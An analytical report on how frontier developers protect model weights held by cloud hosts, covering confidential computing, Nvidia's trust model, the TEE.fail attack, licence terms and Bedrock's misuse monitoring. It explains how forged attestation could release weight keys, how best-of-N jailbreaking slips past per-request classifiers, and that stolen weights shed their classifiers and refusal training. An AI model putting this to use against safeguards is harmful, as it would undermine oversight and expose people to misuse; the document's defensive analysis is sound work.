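A developer and a cloud could also share control, though the paper doesn't include this among its options. The developer would generate a random string *A* as long as the key *K*, keep it, and give the cloud a second string:

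*B* = *K* ⊕ *A*

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Each string on its own looks random and reveals nothing about the key. An enclave that receives both can recover the key, because *A* ⊕ *B* = *K*. Each company would check the enclave's report before sending its string.

| | Cloud runs the key system | Developer runs it | Each company holds a string |
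|---|---|---|---|
| Could the cloud decrypt the stored file alone? | Yes | No | No |
| Could someone who breaks into the developer's key system decrypt a copy of the file? | The developer has no separate key system, but its cloud account is a target | Yes | No, they would also need the cloud's string |
| Who can stop new machines from loading the model? | The cloud, or the developer through its policy | The developer, or the cloud by refusing to start machines | Either company |
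| Main difficulty | The cloud can bypass the policy | The developer must build and protect the system | Both systems must work whenever a machine starts |

The table assumes the developer creates the keys and deletes the complete key afterwards. Shared control keeps the cloud out no better than a key system run by the developer. Its advantage is that a thief would have to break into both companies. This protects the copies in the cloud but not the developer's original weights, which may be easier to steal.

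The developer could also keep its key system offline except when a machine needs to load the model, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for especially risky models. Machines load weights only when they start, so this might be practical for a small, stable service, but a busy service that adds machines all day would need the key too often.

Any of these designs can leave the cloud with an encrypted copy of the weights for months or years. A thief could steal that copy now and wait for the key to leak or for the encryption to weaken.

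Someone also has to run the verifier that checks attestation reports. Cohere's encrypted inference service uses Intel Trust Authority, an attestation service separate from the cloud, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. The cloud therefore doesn't check reports from its own machines. If the machine has an Intel processor, this choice adds no new company to trust, because the developer already depends on Intel's hardware.

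### Accelerators without built-in protection

An accelerator with native support for confidential computing can isolate its own memory, encrypt data that leaves it and sign reports about its state. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs that such a chip allows. In one, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the host passes along data it cannot read. In the other, the CPU decrypts the weights in its own enclave and encrypts them again for the accelerator. Nvidia's confidential VMs use the second design, so a flaw in either chip could expose the weights.

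For accelerators without native support, the paper proposes a bridge that attaches the accelerator to the processor's enclave. Hardware can ensure that only the enclave reaches the accelerator, for example by reserving processor cores for the enclave. It can also use one-way memory, where the enclave writes data that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator returns results the same way.

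A simpler form of the bridge treats the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. This needs no special link, but it puts a complete operating system inside the protected area, which adds code that could contain a flaw.

The paper warns that a bridge is "not airtight" because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator still has to isolate its memory and switch off debugging tools, which could otherwise read the weights.

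Amazon's Trainium machines seem closest to the whole-machine form. Nitro separates the virtual machine, including its accelerator, from Amazon's staff. But Amazon designs the accelerator, the hypervisor and the system that signs the attestation reports, so a developer that wants protection from Amazon as a company gets no independent check from the hardware.

### How Nvidia divides the trust

Nvidia has published a detailed design, last updated in June 2026, for running proprietary models in places the customer controls. Nvidia's *Introduction* presents the design as a way to protect both the developer's weights and the customer's data. A developer that sells access through its own service protects its weights but receives the customer's data, while a developer that makes its model freely downloadable lets customers keep their data to themselves but gives up the weights.

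NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party controls and what it should not be able to reach. The main roles are these:

| Party | Controls | Should have no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the machine image and the key-release rule | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Customer | Who may use the model, and which records to keep | Plaintext weights and their keys |
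| Platform operator | Host machines, firmware, storage and networking | Plaintext weights, keys and the running machine's memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | The attestation program and the tools that check the image | The keys in live use, unless it runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | The approved list, the verifier's policy and the key system | The host and virtual machines, by default |

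On a public cloud, one company could easily be the platform operator, the software supplier and the key-release authority. The separation between these roles would then depend on that company's internal rules. The design keeps the cloud operator out only if someone else controls key release.

Nvidia is less strict about source code than Pattern Labs and Anthropic are. It says the parties need only agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and a release policy, though sensitive deployments may still need a code review. That approach is reasonable for protecting weights when the developer writes the software, but it would be risky on Bedrock, where Amazon writes it.

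The location of the keys is a possible weak point. Nvidia's *Conclusion* states that the model provider controls them, but in the step-by-step flow the provider places them in a key system on the customer's premises. Both can be true if the provider administers the system remotely and tamper-resistant hardware protects the keys. But if the customer's staff can change the key-release policy, they can get the weights. Nvidia acknowledges that its design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator.

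NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the software image to be on the approved list, with remote login and the administrator's command line disabled, before anyone releases a live key. These settings resemble Amazon's for Mantle, but here the key system can refuse to release the key if the image has changed.

Nvidia's worked example is smaller than a frontier deployment. *Reference Implementations* describes a test on Dell servers with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and key-release software from the security company Fortanix. Each GPU has 96 GB of memory, so a terabyte of weights would need at least 11 of them, and they lack NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The test shows the process works on real hardware, but it provides little evidence about serving the largest models.

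### What the hardware could do by late 2026

NVIDIA now supports confidential computing on enough GPUs for a very large model. On its older Hopper GPUs, a confidential service that needed several GPUs had to use every GPU in the connected group. For the B200, NVIDIA at first supported only one GPU per confidential VM. By July 2026 it supported up to eight B200s or B300s with encrypted links between them, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Eight B200s have almost 1.5 terabytes of usable memory.

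On October 21, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run models on dedicated machines that other companies own. 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Nvidia also extended confidential computing support to its Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks. Nvidia says the next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single protected domain.

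"Bare metal" means renting a whole machine that runs no hypervisor from the cloud provider. NVIDIA treats the machine's owner as untrusted in this setup but warns that the tenant's own administrators must still be trusted. This suits Anthropic's and OpenAI's own services, since the developer no longer has to trust the cloud operator and can limit its own staff through internal controls such as two-party approval. It would not keep Amazon out of Bedrock, because the tenant there would be Amazon's own inference team.

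The new option covers hardware that frontier developers already use. Google is adding it to machines with GB300 NVL72 systems, and Azure and CoreWeave support Nvidia's confidential computing in some form, 界面新闻 reports. Claude runs on GB300 systems in Azure, so Anthropic and Microsoft may be able to protect Claude's weights without changing chips. Neither company appears to have said whether they protect the weights this way.

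Connecting many GPUs also makes the tenant depend on the software that directs traffic between them. On the eight-GPU B300 machine that Yin and Wang tested, the host ran this software. The tenant could verify its own virtual machine and each GPU, but not the routing software or its settings. Running that software probably doesn't give the host an easy way to copy a model, because the links are encrypted and GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results rather than weights during inference. A developer renting bare metal may be able to run the routing software itself.

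It is less clear whether the clouds' own chips support confidential computing. Google's TPUs do not yet support it, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. This is a commentator's survey rather than a statement from Google, which may have internal protections or may have added support since. No public source seems to settle whether Amazon's Trainium has native support comparable to Nvidia's. Amazon described one part of such support in 2024, encrypted links for Trainium2, but did not say whether the chip can prove its state to a developer.

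Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. If it protected only the copies on Nvidia GPUs, a host could still take the weights from a TPU or Trainium machine. To keep Amazon or Google out, Anthropic would need adequate protection on every kind of chip it uses in that company's cloud, or would need to keep its most valuable models off the chips without it.

### Who says they protect weights this way?

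The clearest public claims are about models that run outside the developer's usual clouds. Google offers Gemini for customers' own data centres, on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. IT-Online reports that confidential computing protects customers' prompts, their fine-tuning data and "sensitive code in the Gemini models" from unauthorised access.

When Gemini runs in a customer's data centre, Google is the developer that needs protection from the host, the reverse of its position on Vertex AI. A bank or government department that could read the GPU's memory could take Gemini's weights, so Google has a strong reason to use hardware protection. Google doesn't appear to have published who runs the verifier and the key system, which would determine how well the protection keeps the customer out.

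SpaceX's AI business has a similar arrangement with Dell. NVIDIA says the two use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' premises.

Other announcements focus on users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of its devices' AI features, is expanding onto Google Cloud with Nvidia's protection. Nvidia promises that nobody, including the people who built the system, can read users' conversations. The same enclave may protect Apple's models, but the promise doesn't cover them. Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault service, whose existing assurances are also about prompts and answers.

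Anthropic has studied the subject more publicly than most developers, but the 2025 paper contains designs, not a description of how the company serves Claude. OpenAI's service on Google Cloud may become the first major test if the confidential computing Google has planned for it covers the weights and gives OpenAI control of the keys.

### How much performance does it cost?

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Independent measurements range from almost no loss to a loss of more than a third, depending mainly on the software and the workload.

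| Test | Hardware | Model and workload | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating text | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating text | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, with standard software settings | 35–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, at a limited rate of requests | 1.1% |
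| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, generating text continuously | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B, generating text continuously | 27.6% |

In confidential mode, the GPU's calculations run at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal performance. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, because each transfer adds a fixed delay. Inference software makes many small transfers and normally overlaps them, but in confidential mode they have to run one at a time.

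Software changes can remove much of this performance loss. Asad and Grunseid cut the loss on a single GPU to under 1% by sending the GPU its work in larger batches and patching the serving software. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost performance in one test by changing a single scheduling setting.

Confidential mode also slows loading weights, which affects how quickly a service can add machines. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load with the standard software, but Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode.

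If a frontier service needed 100,000 GPUs, a 3% loss would require about 3,100 more to serve the same traffic, and a 27.6% loss would require about 38,000 more. A developer short of GPUs might accept the smaller loss but not the larger one.

Both papers come from companies that work on confidential computing, and Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once. Asad and Grunseid tested models of up to 397 billion parameters, while the largest models have a few trillion, and didn't measure traffic between servers. Still, with well-tuned software, the slowdown seems small enough that speed alone no longer explains a decision not to use confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs.

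### What if the operator attacks its own hardware?

A cloud operator can open its own servers, which gives it the physical access needed for the attack described in *TEE.fail* (October 2025). Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix attacked the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD processors by observing a server's memory traffic. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000.

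The researchers extracted cryptographic keys, in some cases including the secret keys that a processor uses to sign its attestation reports. They took some of these from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. They showed that an attacker could use the stolen keys to make an unprotected GPU workload pass Nvidia's checks. A key management system that relied on those checks could then send the weights' decryption key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it.

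Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier, but they worked only on machines with an older type of memory. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that TEE.fail works on the newer type that the latest processors use. He also notes that the attacker needs both physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part.

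An outside thief would struggle to meet both conditions. A cloud company already has physical access to the machines and usually controls the host software, so it could still reach the weights on affected machines even if the developer holds the key. But far fewer of its employees could do so alone. A remote administrator would need someone in the data centre, and a technician would probably need an administrator's help. Someone who forged login tokens, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft, would still need physical access.

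SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix. NVIDIA also says its design doesn't cover physical attacks. Developers may therefore have to rely on guards, cameras and tamper-evident hardware, most of which the cloud operator controls.

A developer could accept attestation reports only from machines it has registered. This would make a signing key stolen from an unregistered machine useless, but an operator could still try to extract a key from a registered one. Verifiers can reject keys that the chip maker has cancelled, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

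TEE.fail attacked Intel and AMD processors, and its results may not apply equally to other systems. It did not test Nvidia's Grace Blackwell racks, which use Nvidia's own processors, so it doesn't show whether those racks are safe. A design in which only the accelerator decrypts the weights would also keep the decrypted weights out of the processor's memory, but the accelerator would need to prove its state without relying on the processor's keys.

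Physical attacks are probably a greater concern for Gemini in customers' data centres than for Claude in a major cloud. Amazon or Microsoft would risk a very large business by attacking a developer's model, and they restrict who can enter their buildings. Google can't control who enters a customer's building, and each new customer site gives another organisation lasting physical access to a machine that holds the weights.

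## What do contracts allow the cloud to do with the weights?

Hardware protection does little against an operator willing to tamper with its own servers, so developers also rely on contracts. A contract can permit a cloud company to use the weights, forbid it to misuse access it already has, or entitle the developer to evidence and compensation after a breach. It cannot move a host outside the weight boundary, but it affects how many of the host's employees work with the weights, what they may do with them, and what the company loses if it breaches the contract.

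Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology gives it the broadest publicly known rights of any cloud company over another developer's frontier models. Almost none of the equivalent terms between Anthropic and its cloud hosts are public.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft's rights go well beyond running GPT models for Azure customers. In November 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to do so. The remark appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. Nadella had a reason to sound confident, because OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive and Microsoft's customers were worried, but the terms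 the two companies later published broadly support him.

Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) summarised a new agreement in a joint statement on October 28, 2025. The agreement set different time limits for different kinds of technology and tied some of those limits to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

| OpenAI technology | Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 agreement |
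|---|---|
| Models and products, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, with unspecified "safety guardrails" for the post-AGI models |
| Weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code | Microsoft keeps its rights, presumably also through 2032 |
| Confidential research methods, and models meant only for internal use or research | Until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
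| Consumer hardware | None |

Under the statement, Microsoft's rights to the model weights don't end when its rights to research methods do. The statement excludes weights from "research IP", the category with the shorter time limit, and the same sentence says that Microsoft retains its rights to everything on the list of exclusions. The Decoder, a news site about AI, read it the same way.

Models that OpenAI keeps for internal use fall under research IP, so Microsoft apparently had some rights even to models that OpenAI never sold. It is unclear whether those rights included a copy of the weights.

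Microsoft must have the weights of the OpenAI models it runs on Azure. For other models, the licence allows Microsoft to hold a copy but doesn't guarantee that it has one. Neither company has published when OpenAI must hand over weights, which Microsoft teams may open them, or whether Microsoft holds a complete set outside the machines that serve customers.

The agreement also allowed Microsoft to now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power, which the companies described as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. So the companies evidently expected that Microsoft might build on OpenAI's work, and restricted this only at a very large scale.

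### What changed when exclusivity ended

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had amended their agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft also keeps its 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

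Ending exclusivity did not reduce Microsoft's own access. An exclusive licence stops the owner from giving the same rights to others, so once exclusivity ended, OpenAI could add more hosts. OpenAI announced its models on Amazon Bedrock the next day.

The April announcement doesn't mention weights, research methods or the AGI panel. Microsoft almost certainly still has rights to the weights, since a licence to a model would be of little use without them. It is less clear whether its rights to research methods continue on the October terms or the companies have changed them without saying so.

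OpenAI also agreed to release its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. This could affect security, because if OpenAI wanted to keep its newest model off Microsoft's machines for a few months while it tested better protection, it might have to delay the model everywhere else too.

### Licensed to use or only to run

A developer could permit a host only to load a model and answer customers' requests with it. The table compares such a run-only contract with what Microsoft's licence appears to allow. Both columns are partly inference, because the full Microsoft agreement is private and could contain limits that the public summaries omit.

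| What the host might want to do | Run-only contract | Microsoft's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the model to cloud customers | Yes | Yes |
| Build the model into its own products | Only with further permission | Yes |
| Study the weights and architecture | No, beyond what serving requires | Probably |
| Train the model further for its own purposes | No | Probably, since it has rights to the fine-tuning code |
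| Use the technology to develop a rival model | No | Apparently, within the limits on computing power |
| Keep the weights if the hosting arrangement ends | No | Probably, through 2032 |

Both hosts have the same technical ability to copy the weights, but the licensed host has legitimate reasons to give them to more people. Its product teams may need the model, and its researchers may want to examine or adapt it. Each extra team or storage system that holds the weights is another target for an attacker.

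A licence also makes misuse harder to recognise. If a run-only host found a model file on a research team's computers, it would know the file shouldn't be there. At Microsoft the same file might be allowed, so an investigator would have to find out which team had it, what the team was doing with it, and whether the licence covered that use.

The most important difference between run-only and licensed hosts may be whether they can keep the weights after the hosting ends. A developer can tell a run-only host to delete its copies, although it may be unable to confirm that the host has done so. It may have no right to ask a licensed host to delete them until the licence expires.

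### The regulator's findings from 2024

The FTC studied three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It ordered all five companies to provide information, which they did until September 2024, so its staff saw internal documents that no outside researcher could get. The published version of its report is heavily redacted and usually refers to "one partner" or "at least one partnership" without naming it. The report contains no finding on whether anyone broke the law.

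The FTC found that "multiple partnerships" gave cloud companies access to some core technologies, a category that includes models, training methods and source code, sometimes with rights to test or commercialise them. "Multiple" means at least two of the three partnerships, and two of the three were Anthropic's, so at least one of Anthropic's partners must have had such access. This doesn't show that Amazon or Google could freely use Claude's weights. Access to a model could mean early testing through an ordinary interface, and a right to commercialise it could mean permission to sell it on Bedrock.

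Several other findings show how a partnership can spread a developer's knowledge even if nobody copies the weights:

- At least one partnership let the companies exchange employees, who might spend most of their time with the other company. One respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology.
- At least one cloud company had access to the answers its partner's models produced, and planned to train its own models on them.
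- One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive.
- One respondent described a risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research.

Training a new model on another model's answers can transfer some of the other model's abilities. A cloud company with permission to do this with a developer's model has less reason to steal the weights, but the developer has also given away some of the abilities that keeping the weights secret was meant to protect.

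At least one contract effectively required the developer to keep its models on the partner's cloud as good as those on its own service. The developer couldn't release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. So if the partner ran the inference, the developer had to give the partner the weights of every new model it sold.

These findings describe contracts as they stood in 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI have since changed their agreement at least twice, and Anthropic signed new deals with Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April. The old access rights may have survived, but the report is not evidence that they did.

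### Anthropic's stock market filings

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement a US company submits before selling shares to the public, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Companies often attach important contracts to their S-1s, so these filings seemed the most likely place to find the terms on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold Claude's weights.

The exhibits to Anthropic's October IPO filing contain little about what a cloud may do with the weights. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits. Fourteen are material contracts on matters such as pay, offices, a credit agreement and a chip lease, and five more are financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google and the chip company Broadcom. None appears to be a contract for hosting Claude or selling it through a cloud.

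The financing agreements are public but partly redacted. Anthropic blacked out prices for groups of chips, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, the capacity amounts attached to Amazon's, and several prices for converting notes into shares. US rules allow this for information that a company considers confidential and not material to investors. The hosting contracts appear to be missing altogether.

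| Term | What a developer would want | What is public about Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A list of the sites, chips and teams that may hold the weights | Minimum spending and contract dates |
| Intellectual property | Permission to run the model and nothing more | Apparently nothing |
| Audit | A right to inspect access logs, staff permissions and key policies | Apparently nothing |
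| Confidentiality | A duty to keep the weights secret and report a breach quickly | Apparently nothing |
| Liability | Compensation in proportion to the value of the model | Apparently nothing |
| Termination | A right to leave at once and have every copy deleted | Some conditions for ending the contracts early |

The private contracts probably cover most of these subjects. Anthropic has said it requires partners to adopt security controls equivalent to its own, and a company that depends on secret weights would be careless to hand them over without a confidentiality term. But nobody outside the companies can tell how strict the terms are, or whether Anthropic has ever used a right to audit a host.

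The spending terms are much clearer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports minimums of $121.3 billion for Google through July 2033, $110.0 billion for Amazon through April 2036, and $44.9 billion for Microsoft through June 2033. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), the November 10 amendment lets Anthropic end any of the three deals if the supplier commits a material (serious) breach and doesn't fix it. Anthropic can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

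It isn't clear how a host would "fix" the theft of a model. The host could dismiss the employee responsible, delete the copy it found and tighten its controls, but it couldn't prove that no other copy existed. The contracts may treat a leak of weights as an incurable breach. If they don't, the host might keep the contract by repairing its security.

These terms also make it expensive for Anthropic to act on a suspected theft. If it moved Claude off Amazon's machines, it would still owe the minimum payments unless it could establish a breach. Its SpaceX agreements are more flexible, with a 90-day notice period.

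The filings don't give a complete list of potential hosts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its suppliers' and investors' filings and found that only four of 18 business relationships were named by both parties. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud and content-delivery company, but doesn't name it in the prospectus. It is unknown whether Akamai's machines will hold Claude's weights. OpenAI has no comparable public filing, so even less is known about its contracts with hosts other than Microsoft.

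### What the law could do after a theft

In the United States, trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Frontier weights very probably qualify. Sharing them with a host shouldn't end the protection if the host has a duty to keep them confidential. This is one reason for a developer to put that duty in writing.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a developer can sue someone who acquires a trade secret by improper means, or who uses it without consent in breach of a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. A court can order the defendant to stop and award damages for the developer's losses and the defendant's gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, which carry up to ten years in prison for ordinary commercial theft and more for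 theft that benefits a foreign government.

A host is harder to sue over its use of the weights if the developer has licensed it to do more than run the model. If a host that could only run the model gave the weights to its own research team, the developer would have a fairly simple case. OpenAI would have to show that Microsoft had exceeded its licence, which might mean arguing over what counts as a product, a research method or a permitted use.

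If an outsider steals the weights through a host's poor security, the developer's claim against the host would probably rest on the contract, because the host hasn't taken the secret for itself. Cloud contracts commonly limit the provider's liability, often to about a year's fees, though large customers can negotiate exceptions for confidentiality breaches or deliberate wrongdoing. Sean calculates that Amazon's minimum is about $11 billion a year. If a limit of one year's fees applied, Anthropic could recover at most about 1% of the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June. Anthropic may have negotiated much better terms, but no payment would make the stolen copy secret again, and a court order might do little to stop a thief in a country that ignored it.

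### Would the developer find out?

All of these remedies depend on someone discovering the theft and proving it. A host that reads weights from a machine's memory leaves no entry in the developer's logs. An audit could uncover the theft, but the auditor would rely mainly on the host's records. A duty to report breaches helps only when the host knows about them. Even then, the host may not know what happened, as Microsoft found with its stolen signing key.

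How easily the developer can detect a theft also depends on how the thief uses the model. If someone sold access to a stolen copy, the developer might recognise it from its answers to secret test questions. A company that studied the weights privately to improve its own model would leave far less evidence, and similarities between the two models' designs would not prove theft, because engineers can reach similar designs independently.

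A rough calculation shows how much deterrence depends on detection. Suppose that a cloud company gains *G* by misusing the weights, loses *L* if the developer finds out, and faces a probability *p* of discovery. Misuse is a bad bet if

*p* × *L* > *G*

Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April 2026, according to Fortune. Adding the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend gives an *L* of $184 billion. The FTC quotes Anthropic's chief executive predicting in 2024 that training a model would cost as much as $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. If *G* is $10 billion, the expected loss from misuse would exceed the gain when the chance of discovery is above roughly 5%. At a 1% chance, the expected loss would be $1.8 billion.

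These numbers are crude. Promised spending is revenue rather than profit, and the stake wouldn't become worthless, so *L* is too high in those respects. But *L* leaves out criminal penalties and the other developers who would stop trusting Amazon with their models. The stake is also probably worth much more now, since Fortune's figure is based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic. On balance, deliberately copying Claude looks like a poor gamble for Amazon's leaders, even if they expected a fairly good chance of getting away with it.

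The company's potential losses are much less likely to deter individual employees, who don't share them. Fear of dismissal or prison may stop most employees, but that too depends on the chance of being caught.

### Can a developer afford to punish its host?

Even with proof, a developer might hesitate to leave its cloud provider. Anthropic has committed to run its models on Amazon's Trainium chips for the next decade, according to a statement by Amazon's chief executive that Anthropic published. Software written for those chips has to be changed to run on Nvidia's. Moving between clouds can also be slow. The FTC found signs in OpenAI's public code that the company was still moving to Azure 17 months after agreeing to.

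In a dispute with a cloud provider, Anthropic would risk losing customers as well as computing capacity. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That share was worth nearly $8 billion. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending with little or no notice, while Anthropic must keep paying for much of its capacity (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). An interruption in sales could therefore quickly become expensive.

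Some of the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power are also its shareholders and lenders (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). Their stakes give them a reason to protect Claude, but also give Anthropic a reason to avoid suing them. Amazon had committed to invest up to $20 billion more when Fortune reported on its stake. The investors' formal power over Anthropic is more limited, because the company's "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

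Anthropic still has some leverage over its cloud suppliers. Morningstar considers it better placed than smaller developers to cope with capacity shortages because it spreads its computing across several suppliers. That would also make it easier to leave one of them. The suppliers also depend on Anthropic's business. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September. Anthropic could also stay with a host but demand an outside audit or keep its next model off the host's machines, if its contract allows that.

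## Can the developer still monitor, change or withdraw a model that a cloud runs?

A developer that lets a cloud company run its model also gives up direct control over how people use it. The cloud company receives the prompts, installs the software and can turn the service off. The developer can set rules for this by contract, but it depends on the cloud company to follow them.

In June 2026, Anthropic required Amazon customers using Claude Fable 5 to share their prompts with Anthropic. Within four days, it had to ask Amazon to cut off those customers' access to the model.

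### Who supervises a model on Bedrock?

Developers guard against misuse partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and can block them. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, such as one about hacking, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Some safeguards also search stored prompts for misuse that no single request would reveal.

Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of Fable's classifiers, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. On Bedrock, the classifiers almost certainly run on Amazon's machines, since Anthropic's staff have no access to the inference systems there.

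Fable's safety classifiers are separate from its weights. AWS (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, as "the same model without those safety classifiers". Anyone who copied Fable's weights from a host would therefore have the model behind Mythos. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse some dangerous requests. The effects of that training are in the weights, but a thief could probably undo much of it with further training.

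The table compares Bedrock with Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs the inference on Amazon's hardware. It covers Anthropic's most capable models as of November 2026, and some entries are inferred from who operates each service.

| Task | Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the classifiers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Running them | Amazon, almost certainly | Anthropic |
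| Storing prompts for later checks | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Reading flagged prompts | Amazon's staff | A small group of Anthropic reviewers |
| Approving customers for Mythos | Anthropic, though Amazon controls the accounts | Anthropic |
| Installing a new version | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Switching the model off | Amazon, at Anthropic's request | Anthropic |

OpenAI is even less involved in day-to-day supervision on Bedrock. AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's proprietary models for up to 30 days, checks it automatically and doesn't share it with OpenAI. AWS can also suspend a customer who breaks the rules. OpenAI can't read the conversations, though it may receive warnings or statistics under a private agreement.

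On Google Cloud, retained prompts for Anthropic's most capable models stay with Google, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs inference, so it can operate its own safeguards.

### Why Anthropic wanted Bedrock's prompts

Before Fable 5, Bedrock customers could use Claude without Anthropic seeing their prompts. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, Anthropic required all prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every cloud. To use the model on Bedrock, customers had to turn on the "provider_data_share" setting, which let Amazon share their data with Anthropic and allowed human review. In its launch post, AWS warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

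Anthropic's reason was that some attacks only become visible across many requests. It gave the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

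A classifier that judges each of the 300 requests separately would stop 99% of them and probably still fail to prevent the attack. Someone who can see all the requests together would have little trouble recognising it. Anthropic also wanted to find larger campaigns, such as espionage or extortion, spread over many requests.

Customers objected to the change. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a German user who called it a "deal breaker", and another who had a contract with AWS for handling patients' data but none with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between businesses and model developers. He also complained that Amazon gave security teams no warning before the setting went live.

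Microsoft sold Fable to its customers but limited its own employees' use of the model because of the retention rule, according to The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*.

It was unclear where the data would go. In a separate notice on launch day, AWS wrote that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure", and Anthropic also says that retained Bedrock data stays in AWS. Farris suggested that these statements and the warning could both be true if Amazon stored the prompts and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there. The "boundary" would then mark who is responsible for the data rather than where it is stored, as with Claude Platform on AWS.

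None of this changed who could reach Fable's weights. Amazon still held them and ran the inference, but Anthropic gained the prompts, or at least the right to read them.

### How Amazon took over the reviews

By early September, when Fable 5.1 reached Bedrock, customers had to choose a different setting, "aws_review". Under it, Amazon keeps the prompts and answers inside its own boundary for up to 30 days, and AWS said Amazon personnel would carry out the human review. The old setting still exists, but turning it on no longer sends anything to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

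The change came after July 5, when the Japanese IT company Classmethod still had to turn on provider sharing to call Fable through one of Bedrock's endpoints. Customer complaints probably prompted the change, though the companies don't seem to have explained it publicly.

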